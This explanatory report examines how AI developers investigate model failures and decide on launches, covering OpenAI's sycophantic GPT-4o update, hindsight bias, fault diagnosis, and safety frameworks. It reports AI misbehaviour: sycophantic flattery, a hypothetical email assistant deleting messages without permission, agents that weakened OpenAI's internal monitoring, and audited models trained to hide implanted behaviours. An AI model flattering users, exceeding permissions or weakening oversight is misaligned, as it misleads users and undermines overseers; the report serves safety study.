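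The CAST analysts asked why carrying on had made sense to the staff. The wrong reference loaded by default, and the system showed the patient's position as within tolerance. A treatment planner at another site had noticed differences in procedure but attributed them to billing requirements. The department's managers had set no robust procedure for investigating a discrepancy. Other centres in the same organisation had had similar incidents, but staff had not discussed them widely.

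The same approach works for the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI had a goal, set by the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, and the power to hold the update back. It had no good way to observe sycophancy, and whoever approved the launch seems to have had a mistaken picture of the system, believing that the update was subtle and that users' approval meant it was good for them. An investigator who writes this down will want to know where those beliefs came from, not only why the person ignored the testers.

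Several studies that Wong and Pawlicki cite found more contributing factors with CAST than with root cause analysis, although a longer list is not necessarily better. Hospital staff have also found CAST's concepts unfamiliar and its diagrams hard to draw. The software blog Entropic Thoughts accepts this difficulty and recommends analysing fewer accidents in more depth, because a shallow analysis tends to deal only with symptoms.

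Software engineers usually write a blameless post-mortem after a service outage. The team describes the timeline, the effect on users, the contributing factors and the repairs, and assumes that everyone involved acted reasonably given what they knew. The team typically refers to people by role, and managers promise not to punish anyone for what the document contains. A post-mortem is more a format and a code of conduct than a theory of causes, so it can include a fault tree or a CAST diagram. CAST is the most useful of these methods for finding decision points because it requires investigators to record what each decision-maker believed.

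### The four tests applied to two GPT-4o choices

OpenAI left sycophancy out of its pre-deployment evaluations and launched the update despite its testers' doubts. One of these decisions meets the tests better than the other.

OpenAI had plenty of information that could have prompted the missing sycophancy evaluation. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, the worrying emails from users had arrived in March, and OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It is less clear that anyone thought the problem was serious, and staff may have known about the flattery but regarded it as an annoyance. OpenAI also says people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had grown a great deal within a year and had not been a primary focus.

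Someone at OpenAI presumably had the authority to add a sycophancy test, but there may never have been a decision to reject one. In that case, a reviewer has to pick the moment when someone should have thought of it. The strongest candidate is when OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the reward, because a signal that can favour agreeable answers is a good reason to start measuring agreeableness.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the release, since Anthropic had built such a test in 2022 and OpenAI published scores from its own about three months after the rollback. But it is doubtful whether a test would have prevented the harm. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, and might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. The version already in use was also sycophantic, so comparing the new version with it might have shown only a modest increase.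 OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by running its later test on both versions and publishing the scores.

The testers' warning clearly reached the people who decided to launch, because OpenAI describes weighing whether to hold the update back on the testers' subjective impressions alone. It is harder to establish how much weight the warning deserved. In their formal comments, the testers may have said little more than that the model felt slightly off, and Lambert points out that new models often feel odd.

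The value of testers' unease as a warning depends on how often they feel the same about releases that turn out well. Suppose 2 of a company's 20 releases go wrong and the testers were uneasy about both. If they were uneasy about 2 of the 18 good releases, a release that makes them uneasy has a 50% chance of going wrong. If they were uneasy about 10 of the good ones, the chance is only 17%. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, so its reviewers could have looked up what the testers wrote about each.

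OpenAI acknowledges that it made the decision to release the new version. The previous version was already running, so OpenAI could easily have kept it for another week while the testers wrote down which answers bothered them and why. Users would have waited a little longer for better answers in mathematics and science.

A delay of that kind would have prevented the harm only if staff had used it to identify the specific problem behind their vague unease. That seems likely if the Model Behavior team was already discussing sycophancy on Slack, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, and much less likely if the testers had noticed only a change of tone. Cancelling the update would certainly have spared users the April version, but it would have left them with the previous version, which was also sycophantic.

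Overriding the testers is therefore the better supported decision point. It happened at a definite moment, OpenAI knew it was making a choice, and waiting would have had few downsides. But adding the missing evaluation may be more valuable, because it could be run before every later launch, including those where no tester feels uneasy.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the original experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports experiments in which about 370 students at two Israeli universities read descriptions, each roughly 150 words long, of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff gave everyone four possible outcomes and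 asked how likely each had been. He told one group nothing more, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred.

Among the English-speaking students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events and groups, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reporting an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students in a Hebrew-speaking group rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" was rated 4.28 by students given no outcome, 5.78 by those who had read of a British victory, and 4.11 by those who had read of a Gurka victory. A tester's remark that a model felt slightly off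 may likewise seem more important once everyone knows what was wrong with the model.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. This hardly helped, as their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students had to guess how people who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. These results suggest that an instruction is not enough to remove the bias. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) advises supervisors to consider what was known at the time before they comment on a decision. This is sound advice, but supervisors may not manage to follow it from memory.

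Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the "ignore the outcome" instruction on 890 people in 2021 and found a medium-sized mean difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT lists a second failed replication, but its description matches Seda and colleagues' summary almost word for word, so the two may rest on the same data. The bias is probably real, but its size in this kind of task is uncertain.

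A reviewer can also mistakenly judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds were known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

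Across all the matched pairs, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They rated it higher in 44.3% of pairs, rated the failed version higher in 9.3%, and rated both the same in the rest. Many students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

This finding has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. People rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations lower when the patient died, a large difference. Even those who said that outcomes should not count rated it 0.64 standard deviations lower, though that estimate is imprecise. Outcome bias and hindsight bias also seem to be at least partly separate. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back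 on the London Olympics*, report that the two have independent effects on how people evaluate decisions.

All of these experiments used students or volunteers who read short descriptions, so a trained investigator with full records may do better. But hindsight bias can still affect the first of the four tests, because it makes information look clearer than it was, and outcome bias can affect how harshly the reviewer judges whoever made the choice.

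### Do reviews invent the fork in the road?

Some critics go further and argue that reviewers create the decision points they claim to find. Fischhoff compares reasoning back from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the wrong turns that someone starting at the entrance would face. A reviewer who starts from the model's flattery can easily trace it back to the testers' doubts. But the people at the launch had hundreds of signals to consider, by Lambert's estimate, and almost all of them were favorable.

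In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his work on the subject, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. She showed how people blamed the navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack. An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) sums up a similar complaint among engineers as "What You Look For Is What You Find", because investigators often look for someone to hold liable and then accept what they find as the cause.

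The best reply is that records made before the outcome limit how far a reviewer can reinterpret past decisions. If a launch manager wrote "two testers are uneasy, and I am going ahead because the A/B test is positive", then the manager had a choice and knew it. The reviewer should hesitate to claim that there was an obvious alternative if nobody mentioned one in any message or meeting note.

Interviews are a poor substitute for records made at the time. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.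 Similarly, a launch manager may sincerely remember worrying about a model's flattery, or a tester may remember warning about it, when neither did.

This reply has limits too, because people write down only what occurs to them, and those who expect a review may write to protect themselves. A reviewer can also pick the one anxious message out of a thousand cheerful ones. A company could guard against such selective quotation by copying Fischhoff's design. It would give outsiders the files from several launches, with the results removed, and ask which launch they would have stopped. If they picked the bad one no more often than chance, the files contained no warning that people could have recognized at the time. This test would not work well with AI researchers for GPT-4o, because its sycophancy is too well known, but it could work for less public incidents. OpenAI's account of the April launch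 would be more convincing if a check of this kind supported it.

### The dispute over blameless reviews

People who favour blameless reviews argue mainly that investigators depend on the people who were there, and that those people will say less if they expect punishment. Withholding information also does damage before any accident happens. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of managers who write a flawed procedure partly because front-line staff have not been reporting their own unsafe acts.

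Reason (1997) writes that familiar responses such as "write another procedure" and "blame and train" may not make an organisation safer. They persist because they relieve anxiety by letting managers be seen to do something. Leveson argues that the most effective accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones.

Those who want accountability reply that someone made the choice, and that staff have little reason to choose differently if their company never attaches consequences to choices. Although Baron and Hershey present evidence of bias, they partly support this argument. They accept that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows little else, especially when decision-makers have reasons to mislead others about what they knew. The public is in much the same position with an AI developer.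 Baron and Hershey also think that worse consequences generally justify harsher punishment, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew and the damage is a clue to how negligent they were.

Blameless reviews can also protect the wrong people. The practice makes most sense for an engineer who types the wrong command at three in the morning. An executive who releases a product over a colleague's objection has more power, more time to think, and often a financial interest in the decision. According to *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, an article in the industry magazine Chemical Processing, investigators in that industry tend to concentrate on operators and equipment and overlook flawed decisions by management. Some causes never reach the final document, often because of organisational politics. Promising not to blame anyone doesn't prevent these omissions, and may make them look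 principled.

Fischhoff calls it unfair and self-defeating to castigate people who have erred in fallible systems without admitting that the systems are fallible and doing something to improve them. His position is often taken as support for blamelessness, but it also requires action on the system. A company that blames no one and then changes nothing has neither admitted that its systems are fallible nor improved them.

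Many safety specialists favour a compromise called a just culture, in which honest mistakes go unpunished but recklessness and concealment do not. Organisations often separate the inquiry into causes from the disciplinary one, so that the people who investigate causes have no say in discipline. It is hard to decide who should draw the line between a mistake and recklessness, because that judgement is especially prone to outcome bias.

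The conflict is smaller when reviewers identify decision points than when they assign punishment. Without naming anyone or proposing a penalty, reviewers can state that the launch manager read the report a week before release and approved the launch anyway. The company can then change what launch managers must do with such a report. OpenAI's review of the April update also blames no one, but it is less useful because readers cannot tell which role made the launch decision. OpenAI identified the doubters as expert testers but wrote only that "we decided to launch the model".

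## How do developers find the technical cause of unexpected behaviour?

Reviewers need to know what was wrong with the model before they can judge whether delaying its launch would have prevented the harm. Engineers usually collect examples, reproduce the behaviour, rule out the software around the model, find the version in which the behaviour first appeared, and then remove changes to see whether it stops, roughly in that order. This is harder than debugging ordinary software because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a bad answer once and a good one the next time.

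### From complaints to a measured rate

Most investigations start with complaints such as "it has got worse", which engineers can't test. They need the conversations, along with the time, model version and settings for each one. They then run the same prompts many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.

A few attempts are rarely enough to reproduce a fault. If it affects 2% of answers, an engineer who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it. With 200 tries, the chance falls to about 2%. Reliably telling a 2% fault rate in one version from a 1% rate in another requires over 2,000 answers from each. People can't read that many, so engineers often use another model to count the faulty answers, then check a sample of its results by hand.

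### Finding where the behaviour started

Once engineers know how often the fault occurs, they can test what changes that rate. They first run the same weights with the same prompt on a separate, trusted set-up. If the fault disappears, the cause is probably in the serving system, the hardware and software that run the model for users. If it remains, they restore the old system prompt. If the fault still occurs, it probably comes from training.

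Engineers next test earlier versions. If the fault first appeared in one of 16 successive versions, they can test one in the middle, discard half the candidates, and repeat, finding the first faulty version after testing four. This works only if the fault persists in later versions and engineers test each version enough times to measure reliably how often the fault occurs.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated why its models had begun filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. Engineers then found that "Nerdy", an optional personality setting, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy setting as without it.

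The difference might have come from the Nerdy system prompt, which included an instruction to use playful language, so OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher. During training, creature mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the behaviour had spread from the Nerdy setting to the whole model.

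This is good evidence, but OpenAI does not report retraining a model with only that reward signal removed. It removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later drop in mentions of goblins would not show which measure had worked. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex, the company's coding agent, immediately noticed it mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them.

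### Two harmless changes that do harm together

Removing one change is the most direct test of a cause, but it can mislead when changes interact. Suppose the company behind the email assistant makes two changes in the same week. A training update makes the assistant explain its plan first and ask for permission at the end of its reply. A new line in the system prompt limits replies to 40 words. Engineers give each version 1,000 requests to tidy a mailbox and count how often it deletes something without asking:

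| Version | Deletions without asking |
|---|---|
| Old version | 10 |
| Old version with the training update | 11 |
| Old version with the word limit | 9 |
| Old version with both changes | 120 |

The question still appears if only one of the changes is made. It comes last with the update, and first with the word limit, where it fits. With both changes, the explanation often uses up the 40 words, and the assistant deletes the messages without asking. An engineer who tested each change separately would have expected about 10 deletions from both together. OpenAI had this kind of problem with its April 2025 GPT-4o update, whose components had each looked beneficial alone.

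If engineers start from the faulty version instead, removing either change brings the deletions back to about 10, so anyone who removes the word limit first may blame it alone. The training update then stays in the model, and the fault returns the next time someone shortens the replies.

Two changes can also each cause the fault independently. Removing either one then leaves the fault in place, so neither appears to be the cause. Adding each change separately to the old version would reveal both, so engineers need to test additions as well as removals. Ideally they would also test combinations, but ten changes make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible versions. Testing that many may be practical for lines in a system prompt, which take minutes to edit, but it rarely is when each version needs its own training run.

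### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a diagnosis. In early August, users began complaining that Claude, the company's model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent. It eventually found three overlapping faults, all in the serving system.

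The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers unintentionally misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

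About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends so many. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 50 independent requests has about a one in three chance of having at least one go to a wrong server. In practice the requests were not independent, because a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it for follow-up messages. Some people therefore had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished extending it to its partners' cloud platforms two weeks later.

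The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic this fault or the third one affected.

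The third fault did result from two changes interacting. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. On 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it was unsafe only because it had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results.

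This fault was very hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on how many requests the chips processed together, what had run just before, and whether the debugging tools were on. The engineers isolated it with a short piece of code that triggered the error on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching symptoms. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic says much less about how it isolated the other two faults, though it credits users who sent specific examples.

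Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a test task after generating a bad token. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

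Anthropic's public statements changed as the diagnosis progressed. In a notice from around 9 September, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), the company said the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a growing impact from 29 August. It did not give the 16% peak until its full review on 17 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and announced ten minutes later that it had identified the root causes.

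### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic ran a similar investigation the following year, after a month of complaints about Claude Code. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces the complaints to three separate changes. This time Anthropic could quickly confirm that its API and serving system were unaffected, so it only had to search the product built around the model. The report gives dates for each change but not the share of traffic affected.

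The first change needed little diagnosis because Anthropic had made the trade-off deliberately. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its own tests had already shown slightly worse results but much faster answers. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second was a programming error. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The error had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the error hard to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week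 to confirm the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the related code to two models, Opus 4.7 found the error and Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change, on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It says the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes" but doesn't identify those changes, so they may still be in the prompt, just as the training update remained in place in the email example.

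At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems, although Anthropic had promised in 2025 to make its evaluations more sensitive. That promise mainly concerned the serving system, and these faults were elsewhere, but users had reason to be impatient. Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses, and quotes one who appreciated the review but doubted that it had resolved every problem.

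### Comparing two models from the inside

All of these methods require someone to know which behaviour to measure. Researchers have tried to remove that requirement with model diffing, a way to look for differences between two models without specifying them in advance. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They train a separate program, called a crosscoder, to break both models' activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a concept. Their version reserves some features for each model, which makes concepts found in only one model easier to identify.

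They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and strengthening each feature changed the model's answers as expected. In a simulation where the right answers were known, it found more of the concepts unique to one model than two other designs did, but usually produced more false positives. The full set of differences between Llama and Qwen isn't known, so nobody can say what share of them it found.

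Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged the sycophancy of the April GPT-4o update before launch, but they did not test this. The sycophancy would have been hard to detect with a method that looks for features unique to one model, because the previous version was sycophantic too. An investigator would have had to notice that an existing feature had grown stronger.

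*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also notes that it can be hard to attribute a feature to the latest round of training, and that extracted features may not faithfully reflect what the model represents.

Simpler comparisons may work just as well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that using a language model to describe the differences between two models' outputs worked about as well as a method based on internal features. *Diff Mining* (2026) introduces a method that compares the probabilities two versions give to each possible next token, which can shift even when the visible answers look the same. It reports that this method detected hidden training objectives in cases where an earlier method failed. A developer with limited time should probably compare outputs first, because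 that doesn't require training a crosscoder.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

When training caused the behaviour, engineers want to know which examples taught it. Researchers estimate which examples mattered, then sometimes retrain the model once to check. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the more direct test, retraining the model without each example in turn, as computationally infeasible for large models.

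*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced an unexpected behaviour in OLMo 2, an open model, to examples in its published training data. After one stage of training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The researchers measured the direction in which the bad behaviour shifted the model's activations and the direction in which each pair pushed them, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as better than the refusal.

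To check the ranking, they changed the data, retrained the model and sampled 100 answers to each of 120 test prompts. The original model complied 7.63% of the time. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut this to 2.86%, a fall of 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.67%. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 cut it to 1.66%, a fall of 78%, but the ranking accounts for only part of that fall, because swapping 30,000 labels at random also cut the rate to 4.96%. The largest fall, 85%, came from using a variant of the ranking to identify the four models most over-represented among the suspect pairs, then removing every pair whose preferred answer one of them had written.

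The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for an older method. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, asking a language model to find toxic answers worked better. They studied one harmful behaviour in one family of models. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on most other models because developers do not release the data or the intermediate versions.

It is also unclear whether tracing works for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Both the GPT-4o sycophancy and the goblins seem to have come from such rewards. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a small model for producing a nonsense word and tested whether tracing methods could find the answers responsible. The methods scored more than four times better than chance, but so did a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps by the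 size of the update. The control matched or beat the best method in two of three training runs, which suggests the methods were mostly detecting when the model had learned a lot rather than what it had learned.

Retraining gave a much clearer answer. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed the rewarded answers and retrained, and the share of test responses containing the nonsense word was 15 to 35 percentage points lower. Removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect. This is one independent researcher's work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial chatbots, but it is a good reason to use tracing to find possible causes and retraining to test them.

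### Automated auditing

Developers can also ask an AI agent to question a model and report anything strange. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

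The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it used only ordinary chat. The best tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only its outputs. The agent sometimes misread useful evidence. For example, it wrongly diagnosed sycophancy after seeing summaries that described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation.

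Even these success rates are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The researchers had also implanted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. On the models that hid their behaviour best, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%. Stronger agents may do better, and incident investigators usually have complaints to start from. But even a correct audit only describes the behaviour, so engineers still have to find the change that caused it.

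### When the search finds no clear cause

Investigations do not always produce an explanation. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened internal monitoring, but it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Other investigations find several small causes. When users complained in 2025 that Codex had deteriorated, OpenAI's Codex team looked for a single large fault and found none. In the team's report of 31 October, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) blames a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems, some of which the team had already fixed.

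An investigation that finds no large fault may be right, or it may have missed one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch says that a security change released on 1 October 2025 made Codex worse, and that he reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it. If he is right, the fault was already in the released product while OpenAI was investigating. His account does not establish how many of the original complaints the fault explains.

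## When can a developer still stop a faulty model before release?

Anthropic took weeks to diagnose faults in products that people were already using. A developer can stop a faulty model at several points before release: when it chooses the training signals, chooses what to test, sets the scores that count as failure, reviews the launch, begins a staged rollout, and opens the model to everyone. The developer has better evidence about this particular model at each later point, but stopping is usually more disruptive.

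### Decisions made before the results are in

The researchers who train a model choose its reward signals, mostly based on small experiments. The developer loses little by stopping at this stage, because it has not yet paid for a full training run and no customers are waiting. But there is no finished model to examine, so anyone who objects to a signal has to argue from what it seems likely to encourage. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, it would have been hard to predict from the choice of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone that the model would flatter users enough to force a rollback.

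Evaluation teams usually choose what to test. They draw on earlier incidents, users' complaints and threat models, which are written accounts of how a model could contribute to a particular harm. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Adding a test at this point takes some staff time, but a missing test never produces a bad score that would prompt someone to add it.

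By September 2026, OpenAI had far more tests of behaviour than it had for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it misleads users when its search tool is broken, and whether it avoids honeypots (forbidden shortcuts planted by testers) while working on hard hacking problems. OpenAI also simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 Codex tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

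An evaluation is launch-blocking only if the developer has decided what result counts as failure and who must then stop the release. If an evaluation is only tracked, staff record the score, perhaps compare it with the last version's, and launch. A developer can use the same test either way, and can make a tracked evaluation launch-blocking, as OpenAI promised to do for hallucination and deception after the GPT-4o rollback.

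Safety staff can propose a failing score and executives can approve it, using the scores of earlier versions as a guide. This takes little effort before the results arrive but is much harder afterwards, because everyone then knows which failing scores would delay the launch.

Suppose the company behind the email assistant sets a written rule in advance that more than 15 unauthorised deletions in 1,000 requests will stop a release. The old version made 10 and the new one makes 18. The launch manager could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the difference might be chance, that the test requests were unusually hard, and that the new version is better at everything else. But to release it, the manager would have to overrule the written rule, and a later reviewer could see that this had happened.

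### How OpenAI accepts residual risk

OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company decides whether to accept residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This process applies only to severe harms such as mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks.

OpenAI first runs evaluations with performance levels fixed in advance. A model that reaches one of these levels may have entered a new risk tier, so OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attacks by expert red teamers or costly tests by outsiders, and makes a "holistic judgment". If it can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had. It then considers how likely and how large the remaining harm would be with the safeguards in place, and adds a safety margin. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it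 has added enough safeguards.

Developers decide whether to block a launch by judging the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so a high score on a dangerous-capability test does not block it by itself. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol although both had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Instead of withholding the models, it tightened the default restrictions on risky requests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). This is a sensible way to treat capabilities that also have good uses. But the framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that OpenAI exceeded that level.

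OpenAI's duty to record why it accepted a risk, and when that reason may no longer hold, also matters after launch. In a hypothetical record for the email assistant, the company might write that it accepts the risk of wrongful deletions because every customer has nightly backups, and that this reasoning fails if it sells to customers without them. When the sales team signs the first such customer, the record lets someone see that this otherwise routine sale is a reason to revisit the launch decision.

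The follow-up commitments are narrower. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risk and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has seriously weakened, for example because of further training, new integrations or serious incidents. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception is a weakness because people may keep using the old model after the new one is released. The promise to reassess the risk also doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw the model.

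Harmful manipulation gets the least testing before launch. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and thinks many of the risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after deployment. OpenAI may be right about influence operations, which depend on what many accounts do together. But the same reasoning would be a poor argument for releasing a chatbot before checking it for flattery, because testers can find flattery in single conversations.

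### The rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR examined, paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also covered cyber operations and AI systems that do AI research.

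Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company does nothing to reduce it. The first level for the same weapons concerns how much additional harm a model could be expected to cause, at a severe scale, by helping people with low to medium resources. Anthropic's threshold, defined by the kind of person the model could help, is probably easier to test than one based on expected damage, because researchers can recruit science graduates and see how far they get. Google DeepMind's list was longer and included harmful manipulation and misalignment.

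Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its rules in February 2026. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had changed a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had still not set out the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its then-current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

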